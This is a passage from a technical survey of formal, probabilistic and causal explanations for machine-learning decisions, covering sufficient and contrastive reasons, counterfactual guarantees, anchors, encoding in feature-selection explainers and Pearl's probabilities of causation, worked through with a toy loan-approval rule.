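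The solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. It needs a description of the model as constraints, so these methods require access to the model itself. Yu and colleagues encode ordered lists of if-then rules, boosted trees and binarised neural networks as constraints.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For boosted trees, finding one minimal sufficient reason took 1.5 seconds on average, and the reasons averaged nine features. For neural networks, the search took about a quarter of a second, but the reasons averaged almost 20 features. The largest of these networks had only 1,121 parameters, and the search time can grow steeply with model size.

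### Guarantees about impossible inputs

A common objection is that "for all" includes inputs that never occur. Yu and colleagues point out that this makes sufficient reasons longer than necessary, since they must rule out combinations that nobody will ever have. It can also make contrastive sets misleading, since a set may qualify only because of a change that is impossible in practice.

Their remedy is to add background knowledge. If $\varphi(z)$ is true for the inputs that can occur, the guarantee only has to cover those (the arrow means "implies"):

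$$\forall z:\quad \bigl[\varphi(z) \,\land\, z_S = x_S\bigr] \rightarrow f(z) = f(x).$$

In a population where everyone with an income has savings and nobody else does, the loan rule's minimal sufficient reasons for the applicant who has everything are now {income} and {savings}, because each implies the other. The only minimal contrastive set is {income, savings}, since nobody can lose one without losing the other. The duality still holds, because its proof does not require every input to be possible.

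Yu and colleagues prove that every minimal sufficient reason contains a sufficient reason that is minimal under the constraints, and that every contrastive set that is minimal under the constraints contains an ordinary minimal contrastive set. On a census income dataset, the smallest sufficient reasons for a binarised network shrank under the constraints from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0, while the smallest contrastive sets grew from 1.4 to 2.15.

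The shorter reasons can be strange. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least two of income, savings and a guarantor, and every applicant without a guarantor has both of the others. Then having no guarantor is, by itself, a sufficient reason for approval. Yu and colleagues use a version of this example for a different purpose, to show that the new reasons need not be part of any old one. The reason is correct about the people who apply, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how the bank decides. The same conflict arose between independent and conditional removal, and constraints do not resolve it.

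The constraints also have to be true. Yu and colleagues extract them automatically as if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "every husband is married". On new data the rules were more than 99% accurate on average, but there were about 2,000 rules per dataset, so a new applicant could easily break one, and the guarantee would then not apply to her. A second algorithm identifies which rules an explanation relies on, so that a person can reject the explanation if a rule looks doubtful.

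An unconstrained guarantee avoids this problem because it holds even for applicants unlike anyone in the data. This seems worth a longer explanation when checking a model before release. A customer who wants a short answer may reasonably prefer the constrained version if the bank also discloses the assumptions.

### Axioms for explanations from a dataset

People outside the company sometimes can't describe the model as constraints and have only a dataset with the model's predictions. They can still check whether a proposed reason holds for everyone in the dataset. This is quick, but reasons found this way can contradict each other.

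Amgoud and colleagues study this problem with ten axioms for explainers, meaning methods that return a set of explanations for each input. Four of them matter most here:

- Feasibility: an explanation uses only values that the input actually has.
- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
- Irreducibility: removing any value from an explanation makes it fail for someone in the dataset.
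- Coherence: if two inputs get different predictions, no possible input fits an explanation of each.

They prove that no explainer based on a dataset can satisfy all four. Their counterexample has three inputs, which we can restate as a dataset of three bank applicants. The bank sends the applicant with only savings to a human reviewer, approves the one with only an income, and rejects the one with neither. The only irreducible explanation for the review is "has savings", and the only one for the approval is "has an income". A new applicant with both would fit both explanations, although she can get only one outcome.

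The conflict disappears if we can reason about every possible input. Two sufficient reasons for different predictions cannot fit the same input, because the model would have to give it both predictions. With full access to the model, minimal sufficient reasons are therefore coherent, and every input has one.

A method that has only a dataset cannot satisfy all four axioms. Amgoud and colleagues give up irreducibility. They argue that the law may entitle people to an explanation and that contradictory explanations are wrong, whereas an explanation with unnecessary details is merely too long. They also describe every method that satisfies the other three axioms. Each chooses a set of mutually consistent reasons that covers everyone in the dataset.

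Coherence can make explanations much longer. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals, "gives milk" is enough to identify an antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to identify a crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but nothing rules out an animal that does, so the two reasons conflict. One coherent method accepts only reasons that conflict with no other valid reason, and it gives a minimal explanation for the antelope that uses 14 of the 16 features.

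Another method fits a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole dataset, and then explains the tree. The antelope's explanation is again "gives milk", and the crow's becomes "gives no milk and has feathers". These explanations are short and coherent, but they are guarantees about the tree, and the model may behave differently outside the dataset.

### Five families of counterfactual explanation

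*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) applies the same approach to explanations of how a decision could have been different. It identifies five families of these explanations. Some list feature values to give up, while others list values to acquire. The families differ most clearly when features have more than two values.

In their example, a model suggests where to take a friend. It suggests the beach if the day is hot. It suggests the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema. Suppose the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the model suggests the cinema. The table gives the minimal explanations of each type.

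| Type | What it names | Explanations | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | values that every cinema case has | none | no |
| Local necessary | current values that, if all replaced, always change the suggestion | none | no |
| Global sufficient | values that rule out the cinema in every case | hot; mild and climbing; freezing and skiing | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | values that rule out the cinema in every case, all new to this one | hot; mild and climbing | no |
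| Credulous sufficient | new values that change the suggestion in this case | hot; skiing; mild and climbing | yes |

"Skiing" is only a credulous reason, because it depends on the day being freezing. On a mild day, the model's output for a friend who likes skiing is "cinema".

For each family, a theorem identifies the axioms that only methods returning explanations of that type can satisfy. Some of these theorems establish little because their axioms almost repeat the definitions. For example, the axiom for global sufficient reasons requires that no input containing the named values gets the original prediction, which is how Amgoud and Cooper define such a reason.

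Their impossibility results are more useful. One is that no method can always name some current values whose replacement changes the decision, whatever replaces them. In the cinema case, for example, the suggestion stays the same if the friend likes climbing instead, if the day is mild instead, or if the day is mild and she likes skiing.

Amgoud and Cooper use the same distinction to criticise contrastive sets. The friend's activity is a contrastive set here because changing it to skiing changes the suggestion. But changing it to climbing does not, and a contrastive set doesn't identify which change works. They conclude that such sets are useless to people when features have more than two values. This criticism is fair if the explanation contains only the set, but a solver that finds a contrastive set also finds an input that proves it, and the explanation can include that input.

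They also suggest that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones, because one necessary reason can stand for many possible changes. They infer this from research on people's preference for short explanations, and it helps little in cases like the cinema example, where no necessary reason exists.

### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Most counterfactual methods return a single altered input with a different prediction. Someone who follows the advice may find that another of her circumstances has changed in the meantime and that the advice no longer works. Ignatiev and colleagues address this by also naming the features that must stay as they are. Their conjunctive counterfactual explanation consists of a set $C$ of features to change, an altered input $y$ that supplies their new values, and a set $K$ of features to keep. All other features are free:

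$$\forall z:\quad \bigl[z_C = y_C \,\land\, z_K = x_K\bigr] \rightarrow f(z) \neq f(x).$$

The loan rule rejects an applicant who has savings but no income and no guarantor. The explanation she receives is "get an income and keep your savings", and following it guarantees approval whether or not she finds a guarantor.

The method combines the two kinds of set from the duality theorem. It first finds a minimal contrastive set $C$ for the original input $x$, along with an altered input $y$ that differs from $x$ only in the features in $C$ and gets a different prediction. It then finds a minimal sufficient reason for the prediction at $y$. The features in that reason but outside $C$ are the ones to keep unchanged. In the example, $C$ is {income} and the sufficient reason for the new approval is {income, savings}, so savings is the feature to keep unchanged.

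This works because any sufficient set $A$ for $y$ must contain all of $C$. An input with $y$'s values on $A$ and $x$'s values elsewhere has $y$'s prediction, because $A$ is sufficient. This input differs from $x$ only on features in both $A$ and $C$. If $A$ left out part of $C$, changing only part of $C$ would alter the prediction, and $C$ would not be minimal.

Background constraints can invalidate this argument by making the mixed input impossible. In the population where income and savings always go together, an approved applicant with a guarantor can lose the loan only by losing both income and savings. But having no income is then a sufficient reason for rejection, and that reason does not include savings.

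Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets of features to change are the same as the minimal contrastive sets. Their definition adds the guarantee about the free features. They compare it with an account of counterfactuals by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, which considers all the closest cases in which the decision differs. With closeness measured by the number of changed features, a search for all such cases in the boosted trees timed out after five minutes on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. Some of the completed searches found thousands of cases. The new method finished on every prediction, in about two seconds on average.

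The guarantee usually requires no additional changes. The method changed no more features than DiCE, a popular tool that returns single altered inputs, in 87% of cases for trees and 80% for neural networks.

How much the guarantee covers depends on the model. On average, 58% of the features were free for trees but only 17% for neural networks, where 22% of cases had no free features. Choosing an altered input further from the neural network's decision boundary raised the average share of free features to 22% and cut the cases with none to 12%. When no features are free, the guarantee covers only the altered input itself, so it adds nothing to an ordinary counterfactual.

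## Sufficiency as a probability

The minimal sufficient reasons that Ignatiev and colleagues found for neural networks contained almost 20 features on average. Few people can keep that many in mind, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives this as a reason for relaxing the guarantee. The strict definition rejects five features that determine the prediction for all but one in a million of the inputs that share them, just as it rejects five features that determine nothing about the prediction. A probabilistic definition can accept the first set and still reject the second.

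### Allowing exceptions

A set $S$ is sufficient to degree $\delta$ if the prediction survives with probability at least $\delta$ when we redraw the other features from a stated distribution:

$$\Pr\bigl[f(x_S;\, X_{\bar S}) = f(x)\bigr] \geq \delta.$$

If every input has some chance of coming up, $\delta = 1$ gives back the strict definition.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied an early version in which every redrawn feature is an independent fair coin flip. Because approval counts as 1, the degree for an approved applicant is then the value $v(S)$ under independent removal. Under the loan rule, income alone has a value of 3/4, so it is sufficient when $\delta = 0.7$. The aim here is to find a small set with a high value, whereas Shapley values divide such values among the features.

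Like Shapley values, the degree depends on whether draws are independent or conditional. It also varies between applicants. Bassan and colleagues define a global version that averages it over everyone. For income under the loan rule, with coin flips, the average is 13/16. This exceeds 3/4 because having no income fully determines the decision.

Many models compute a score and approve anyone above a cut-off, and the definition doesn't take into account how far above. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. One set of features guarantees a score of 0.51, while another gives 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.4 otherwise. The first is sufficient to degree 1 and the second only to degree 0.9, but their average scores are 0.51 and 0.93. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) prefer to look for a small set with a high average score. The average is also easier to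 compute for several types of model, and it gives a lower bound on the probability that the decision stays the same. If the average is $E$, the cut-off $T$ and the highest possible score $U$, that probability is at least $(E - T)/(U - T)$. For the second set, where $U$ is 0.99, the bound is about 0.88, close to the true 0.9.

### Anchors

A popular method of this kind, introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), looks for rules called anchors. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and whose precision reaches a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.95. Precision is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for altered inputs that also satisfy the rule. For a film review that a model classed as positive, the anchor was that the text contains "not" and "bad". Among rules that are precise enough, the method selects for the highest coverage, the probability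 that an altered input satisfies the rule. Under the loan rule with coin flips, having an income and savings is an anchor with precision 1 and coverage 1/4.

The method only needs to run the model. It starts from an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision, until the rule reaches the threshold with high confidence. An extended version searches more widely. Because the method estimates precision by sampling, the claim that precision is at least 0.95 itself holds only with high probability. *A Sea of Words* (2022) adds that the default software minimises the rule's length instead of maximising its coverage, which can take a lot of computation.

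In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs with less effort and higher precision with anchors than with linear explanations. Anchors can also expose a model's faults. One model predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. An anchor for it included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair.

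The threshold means little when one prediction is very common. If a bank approves 96% of applicants, the empty rule is an anchor for every approval, so the explanation contains no features. The altered inputs can also be a problem. For a picture of a beagle, the method kept parts of the dog and pasted other pictures over the rest, which Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call "quite unrealistic".

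### Adding a feature can make a set less sufficient

Adding features to a strictly sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The debt rule shows that the degree of sufficiency can fall. For the applicant who has a debt and a guarantor, with the unknown features as fair coin flips, the rule gives:

| Known features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| debt | 1/2 |
| guarantor | 1 |
| both | 1 |

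The 3/4 is an average over two groups. The rule approves everyone without a debt and half of those with one, so learning that the applicant has a debt lowers her probability of approval to 1/2. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of the anchor search, describes precision as rising whenever a rule gains a condition, but adding the debt condition here lowers it.

This also breaks the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets, whose proof relied on a contrastive set staying contrastive when features are added to it. Redrawing the guarantor alone changes the decision half the time, but redrawing the guarantor and the debt together changes it only a quarter of the time. At $\delta = 3/4$, {guarantor} is contrastive because redrawing it changes the decision more than a quarter of the time. The empty set is nevertheless sufficient, although it shares no feature with {guarantor}.

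The deletion algorithm can also fail, because a set is no longer guaranteed to be minimal when no single feature can be removed from it. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with three binary features. The tree outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), the empty set is sufficient to degree 5/8, every set of one or two features to degree 1/2, and the full set to degree 1. With $\delta = 5/8$, the algorithm cannot remove any single feature, so it returns all three even though the empty set meets the threshold. An upward search with a threshold of 0.95 correctly returns all three features, but its precision first falls to 1/2, so precision is not a reliable measure of the search's progress.

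For decision trees in general, finding a minimal set is computationally hard. Arenas and colleagues show that the problem becomes easy if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. Freeing a feature whose value is 0 then never makes approval less likely, so for an approved applicant we can free all of these features first. Fixing more of the remaining features at 1 never makes approval less likely either, so the deletion algorithm works on them as before.

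Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed. They cite an earlier experiment with decision trees in which 99.8% of such sets were truly minimal, so exceptions may be rare in practice, at least for trees. For binarised neural networks, they report explanations between one third and two thirds shorter than the strict ones, which is a large gain, but without the guarantee that strict explanations provide.

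### Sufficiency and necessity on average

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure both notions with average outputs. With $v$ for the average output when only some features are known, and $N$ for the set of all features, they use two distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) = |v(N) - v(S)|, \qquad \Delta_{\text{nec}}(S) = |v(N \setminus S) - v(\emptyset)|.$$

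A set is $\varepsilon$-sufficient if the first distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so that knowing $S$ almost reproduces the prediction. It is $\varepsilon$-necessary if the second is at most $\varepsilon$, so that without $S$ the model does little better than knowing nothing. Small numbers are good in both cases. For the loan rule with coin flips, $v(\emptyset)$ is 3/8 and the distances are:

| Set | $\Delta_{\text{suf}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{nec}}$ | Contrastive? |
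|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1/4 | 1/8 | yes |
| income, savings | 0 | 1/8 | yes |
| savings, guarantor | 1/2 | 3/8 | yes |
| all three | 0 | 0 | yes |

Savings and guarantor form a contrastive set but score poorly on necessity. If we know only that she has an income, the rule approves 3/4 of such applicants, far more than the overall rate of 3/8. A set is contrastive if at least one change to its features alters the decision, whereas this kind of necessity requires the remaining features to be uninformative on average.

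The debt rule shows a flaw in the second distance. Forgetting the debt leaves the output at 1, and forgetting the guarantor lowers it to 1/2. Both results are 1/4 away from $v(\emptyset)$, which is 3/4, so the two features look equally necessary. The definition fails to distinguish a removal that leaves the output unchanged from one that lowers it below the average.

Bharti and colleagues combine the two distances and look for the set, up to a chosen size, with the lowest total:

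$$\Delta_{\text{uni}}(S) = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{suf}}(S) + (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{nec}}(S).$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If a set's total is $\varepsilon$, the set is $\varepsilon/\alpha$-sufficient and $\varepsilon/(1 - \alpha)$-necessary, because neither term can be negative.

Bharti and colleagues also prove a partial substitute for the lost duality. An $\varepsilon$-sufficient set and an $\varepsilon$-necessary set must share a feature if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between the prediction and $v(\emptyset)$, and if one of the two sets keeps its property however many features we add to it. They call such a set super-sufficient or super-necessary.

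To see why, suppose that $S$ is super-sufficient and shares nothing with a necessary set $C$. The set of features outside $C$ then contains $S$, so its average output is within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction. But $C$ is necessary, so the same average is within $\varepsilon$ of $v(\emptyset)$. The prediction and $v(\emptyset)$ would then be at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, which contradicts the first condition. The argument for a super-necessary set is similar.

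The size bound follows from taking the union of a super-sufficient set with $\tau_1$ features and a super-necessary set with $\tau_2$. The union has both properties, so its combined distance is at most $\varepsilon$. It has at least as many features as the larger set and, because the two sets overlap, fewer than $\tau_1 + \tau_2$. For the loan rule with $\varepsilon = 1/8$, {income, savings} is super-sufficient and {income} is super-necessary, and their union has two features.

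A further theorem links the combined distance to Shapley values. It treats $S$ and the remaining features as two players in a game with payoff $-|f(x) - v(S)|$, and states that the Shapley value of $S$ is at least $|f(x) - v(\emptyset)| - \Delta_{\text{uni}}(S)$. The formula allows any $\alpha$, but the bound is reliable only at $\alpha = 1/2$. For {income, savings}, the bound at $\alpha = 0.9$ would be 0.6125, which exceeds the Shapley value of $9/16 = 0.5625$.

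Their experiments test how much the choice between sufficiency and necessity matters. They trained a linear regression on artificial data and a random forest on Californian income data, each with ten features. For each model, they explained 100 predictions using sets of up to three, six or nine features. With a limit of three, the chosen set changed steadily as $\alpha$ rose. With a limit of nine, the regression's sets changed little until $\alpha$ passed 0.8 and then changed sharply.

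In the image experiments, the sufficient regions of brain scans with several haemorrhages covered one or two of the haemorrhages but never all, while the necessary regions included at least part of each. When Bharti and colleagues masked the necessary region of one scan, the network's output fell to about 0.64, its output for the average image. With a cut-off of one half, the scan would still have been classified as showing a haemorrhage, so a region can be "necessary" in this sense without the decision depending on it.

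They also trained a network that recognised smiles with about 94% accuracy. For this network, the smile itself was sufficient but not necessary. When they kept the rest of the face and generated a new mouth region, the new faces still smiled, because the eyes and dimples still indicated a smile. When they also removed the eyes and dimples, half of the generated faces had no smile. In a comparison on 100 faces, established methods such as integrated gradients often found sufficient regions but not necessary ones. This is weak evidence against those methods, because only the new methods optimised the quantities that the test measured.

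### Scoring explanations of text

Researchers who work with text use similar distances to grade explanations. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, starts from the probability $p(x)$ that a model gives to its own prediction for a text $x$. If $r$ is the set of words in the explanation, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them, the two scores are

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r).$$

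A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name, and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose a model assigns a 0.90 probability that "the film was not bad" is positive, 0.85 given only "not bad", and 0.55 given only "the film was". The explanation "not bad" then has a sufficiency score of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.

Comprehensiveness compares the prediction on the reduced text with the original prediction instead of an average, which avoids the flaw in the debt rule example. If coin flips replaced the missing features in that example, comprehensiveness would give debt a score of 0 and the guarantor a score of 1/2.

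But a model trained on whole reviews has never seen "the film was" as a review. The 55% may reflect the importance of "not bad", or only the model's reaction to a fragment. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, raise this objection to any test that hides features from a model trained on complete inputs. ROAR avoids the problem by training a new model on the masked inputs, but the score then describes the new model, and retraining makes cheating possible.

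### Explanations that encode the answer

L2X, a method for generating explanations quickly, trains a selector network and a predictor network together. The selector receives the whole input and chooses which features to pass to the predictor, which receives only those. Jethani and colleagues trained this pair on handwritten digits and allowed the selector to pass only one pixel. The predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy.

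No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position. The same method works for the loan rule. The selector can show the savings answer when the rule approves and nothing when it rejects, and the predictor will always be right. An applicant with an income and a guarantor would then receive "no savings" as the explanation for her approval.

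Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training rewards this behaviour. The best strategy never shows more than one feature if the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalises every extra feature.

The selector can also omit a feature that determines which others matter. Suppose a bank looks only at savings if an applicant has a job, and only at the guarantor if she does not. If the selector shows whichever of the two the bank used, the predictor can infer from that choice whether she has a job, so the explanation can omit her job status. In medicine, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a cardiac scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death, and an explanation of this kind would leave out the blood test.

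### Repairs and newer tests

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a separate network trained on inputs with features hidden at random. Because the hiding does not depend on the input, the network cannot learn a code from it and instead learns to predict the label from the visible values alone. Masked inputs also resemble the data it was trained on. With coin flips, it would give an applicant who has savings a 1/2 chance of approval, which exposes the trick in the loan example. A companion method, REAL-X, trains a selector against such a network.

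EVAL-X estimates conditional averages, so it can credit features that the model ignores, as conditional removal does. It also has to learn the right answer for every possible choice of visible features, and a bad score may result from its failure to do so rather than from a bad explanation.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define the problem more generally. An explanation encodes if its choice of features carries information about the label beyond the values of those features. They prove that earlier tests, including EVAL-X, can rank an encoding explanation above one that does not encode. In the example of the bank that looks at savings or the guarantor, when the inputs are coin flips, an applicant who has savings gets the loan 3/4 of the time. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding explanation "savings" above an empty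 one, which is uninformative but does not encode. Their own test, STRIPE-X, penalises the extra information in the choice. They used it on a large language model's explanations of sentiment and found encoding, even though they had prompted the model to avoid it.

Another approach prevents encoding instead of detecting it. SUWR, the method in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), selects features one at a time without access to the full input. Each choice can depend only on values already in the explanation, so it cannot reveal anything else. In the bank example above, SUWR could use the applicant's job only by selecting it first, so the job would appear in the explanation. However, the method can select features that turn out to be unnecessary. If it checks income, savings and guarantor in that order, an applicant with an income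 and a guarantor but no savings gets all three as her explanation, although income and guarantor would have been enough.

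## Sufficiency and necessity as causal notions

If the loan rule's inputs are fair coin flips, the rule approves half of the applicants who have savings. But half of those approved also have a guarantor and would have got the loan without savings. To find out how often savings make the difference, we must compare each applicant's decision with the one she would get if someone changed only her savings. On the causal view, sufficiency and necessity are both about what would happen under such interventions.

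### Pearl's three probabilities

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in 1999, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies how to estimate them. In the notation used here, $x$ means that a factor is present, $y$ means that the outcome occurs, and $x'$ and $y'$ mean that they are absent. $y_x$ means that the outcome would occur if someone made the factor present.

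- The probability of necessity is $PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$. Given that the factor and the outcome both occurred, would removing the factor have removed the outcome?
- The probability of sufficiency is $PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$. Given that both were absent, would adding the factor have produced the outcome?
- The joint probability is $PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$. How often does the outcome occur with the factor and fail to occur without it?

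For savings under the loan rule, there are four equally likely cases:

| Income | Guarantor | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | approve | reject |
| no | yes | reject | reject |
| no | no | reject | reject |

Savings make a difference only in the second row, so the joint probability is 1/4. Approved applicants with savings come from the top two rows, and half of them needed their savings. Rejected applicants without savings come from the bottom three rows, and savings would have helped a third of them. The same calculation for income gives:

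| Factor | Necessity | Sufficiency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| savings | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

One identity links the three:

$$PNS = P(x, y)\,PN + P(x', y')\,PS.$$

The equation holds because anyone for whom the factor makes the difference either has both the factor and the outcome or has neither. For income, the right-hand side is 3/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/4. For savings, it is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4.

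The probability of necessity therefore describes approved applicants with savings, while the probability of sufficiency describes rejected applicants without savings. The applicant with all three assets belongs to the first group, whose probability of necessity is 1/2. Her own probability of necessity is 0, because she has a guarantor and would be approved even without her savings. The probability of sufficiency, 1/3, does not apply to her. It is lower than the 1/2 that savings scored as a degree of sufficiency in the previous section, because that figure includes people whom the rule approves even without savings.

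### When the probabilities can be calculated

To estimate sufficiency and necessity for a model that we can run, we need only a distribution of inputs. We draw applicants, change one input and run the model again. Outside the model, a borrower either has a guarantor or does not, so nobody can observe whether she would have repaid in the other case.

Suppose a bank assigns guarantors at random, and 60% of borrowers with a guarantor repay, compared with 40% of those without. Perhaps 20% of borrowers repay only with a guarantor, 40% always repay and 40% never do, or perhaps 60% repay only with a guarantor and 40% repay only without one. Both possibilities fit the experiment, so the probability that a guarantor is both necessary and sufficient for repayment could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6.

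Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions remove this ambiguity. Exogeneity means that people with and without the factor would respond to it in the same way, as in a randomised experiment. Monotonicity means that adding the factor never prevents the outcome. Together they give

$$PNS = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x'), \qquad PN = \frac{PNS}{P(y \mid x)}, \qquad PS = \frac{PNS}{P(y' \mid x')}.$$

The loan rule with coin flips satisfies both assumptions. It approves 1/2 of applicants with savings and 1/4 of those without, and the formulas return 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3 as before.

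Under monotonicity, which here means that guarantors never prevent repayment, the bank's joint probability would be 0.2. But some borrowers may feel less pressure to repay when somebody else is liable, and ordinary lending data can reveal this. Suppose that half of borrowers find a guarantor when they make their own arrangements, and that 80% of those with a guarantor and 60% of those without one repay, or 70% overall. If monotonicity held, at least 70% would repay when everyone had a guarantor, but only 60% did in the experiment. Monotonicity is therefore false here, and Tian and Pearl's bounds for the combined experimental and lending data put the joint probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

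The combined data also show that guarantors were necessary for at least three quarters of the borrowers who found one and repaid. With no guarantors, 40% of all borrowers would repay. This includes the 30% who repaid without one, so at most another 10% repaid with a guarantor they did not need. That is at most a quarter of the 40% who repaid with a guarantor. Without further assumptions, neither the experiment nor the lending data alone would limit the share for whom guarantors were necessary.

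More recent work extends these bounds. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove a single theorem that gives the tightest possible bounds for factors and outcomes with any finite number of values. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow the bounds.

### Inverse and converse necessity

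Watson and colleagues propose a framework that covers logical, probabilistic and causal versions of both notions. The user supplies a model $f$, a distribution of inputs, a list of factors and an order of preference among them. A factor $c$ is any yes/no property, such as having an income and savings. Its sufficiency and necessity for an outcome $y$ are

$$PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1), \qquad PN(c, y) = P(c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y).$$

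For savings and approval, the sufficiency is 1/2. The necessity is 2/3, because two thirds of approved applicants have savings.

Watson and colleagues' notion of necessity differs from Pearl's even without interventions. The statement "if savings, then approval" has a converse, "if approval, then savings", and an inverse, "if no savings, then rejection". In logic the two are equivalent, so either can express that savings are necessary. But their probabilities can differ. In this example, 2/3 of approved applicants have savings, while the rule rejects 3/4 of applicants without savings. Watson and colleagues use the converse, whereas Pearl's necessity is a causal form of the inverse. They can reproduce Pearl's probabilities with a suitable distribution, and they point out that Pearl has no counterpart to their converse.

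The converse measure is useful for showing how many approvals an explanation covers, but it does not establish that the factor affects the decision. If the bank also records a coin flip that its rule ignores, half of all approved applicants have heads, so heads gets a necessity of 1/2. A property that every applicant has gets 1, even if the rule ignores it. Pearl's probability of necessity is 0 for both ignored factors.

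Watson and colleagues use it to measure coverage in their algorithm, LENS. LENS searches for the most preferred factors whose sufficiency reaches a threshold and reports how many of the outcomes they cover together. With a threshold of 1 and factors that list assets, it would explain approval under the loan rule with "income and savings" and "income and guarantor". Each covers two thirds of approvals, and together they cover all approvals.

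On credit applications and spam emails, LENS found sets with higher sufficiency than SHAP's top-ranked features at every size from one to nine. This result was nearly guaranteed, because LENS searches all the sets for the quantity that the test measures. The comparison with Anchors is more informative, since both methods had a target sufficiency of 0.9. Anchors missed the target for 14 of 100 credit applications, and LENS for none. LENS also found smaller changes than DiCE for most of 50 people in a census dataset. But it has to enumerate every set of features, which is impractical for images unless someone first groups the pixels.

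LENS can give different results when it accounts for features affecting each other. For one rejected 23-year-old, it first treated the features as independent, then used a causal model that the researchers had assumed for illustration. With the causal model, single changes early in the causal chain, such as being a year older or being female, became enough to reverse the decision. These may be causes of the decision, but no one can follow them as advice. The threshold was also zero, so the listed changes may not reliably reverse the decision.

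### Causes in a single case

Pearl's probabilities describe groups, but an approved applicant may want to know what caused her own approval. Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. For the applicant with all three assets, only income passes, because either savings or a guarantor is enough alongside it.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Savings fit this description because they belong to {income, savings}, one of the two minimal sufficient reasons for approval. Mackie also held that a factor is the cause on a particular occasion only if no sufficient condition that omits it is present. The applicant's savings fail this requirement because her income and guarantor are sufficient for approval without them.

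Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, reach a different conclusion. They consider two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest, where either match alone would start the fire. If the second match had not been dropped, the fire would have depended on the first, so they count the first match as a cause. By the same reasoning, the second match is also a cause, and savings and the guarantor are both causes of the approval. Halpern later revised the definition so that we can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The guarantor then stays in place when we test savings, so savings are a cause only in combination with the guarantor.

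Halpern and Pearl distinguish causes from explanations, which depend on what the listener knows. They define an explanation as a fact that the listener does not know for certain but that would be a cause if true, whatever else she is unsure about. For example, someone who knows that a lung cancer patient worked with asbestos may need to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows that asbestos causes cancer may need to hear that the patient worked with it.

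*Mathematical Explanations* (2024) gives Halpern's 2016 version, which makes sufficiency an explicit requirement. Bringing about the stated facts must produce the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible. At least one of the facts must be part of a cause, and none may be superfluous. For a listener who knows the loan rule but nothing about the applicant, the explanations are "income and savings" and "income and guarantor", the two minimal sufficient reasons. Savings alone are not an explanation for her, but they are enough if she already knows about the income.

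This captures how the same answer can be informative to one person and incomplete for another, which the logical definition misses. It does not guarantee a helpful answer. If a listener knows that the applicant has both an income and a guarantor, she could already have worked out the approval, yet savings still qualify as an explanation for her. A bank also rarely knows what each customer knows. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) avoids this problem by defining explanations for a single situation, without a listener.

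### Explanations that people can act on

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) applies these ideas to people who act on a model's explanations. In one example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings exceeds 225,000. Her savings are an initial deposit plus 30% of her income. With an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000, she has savings of 40,000 and qualifies.

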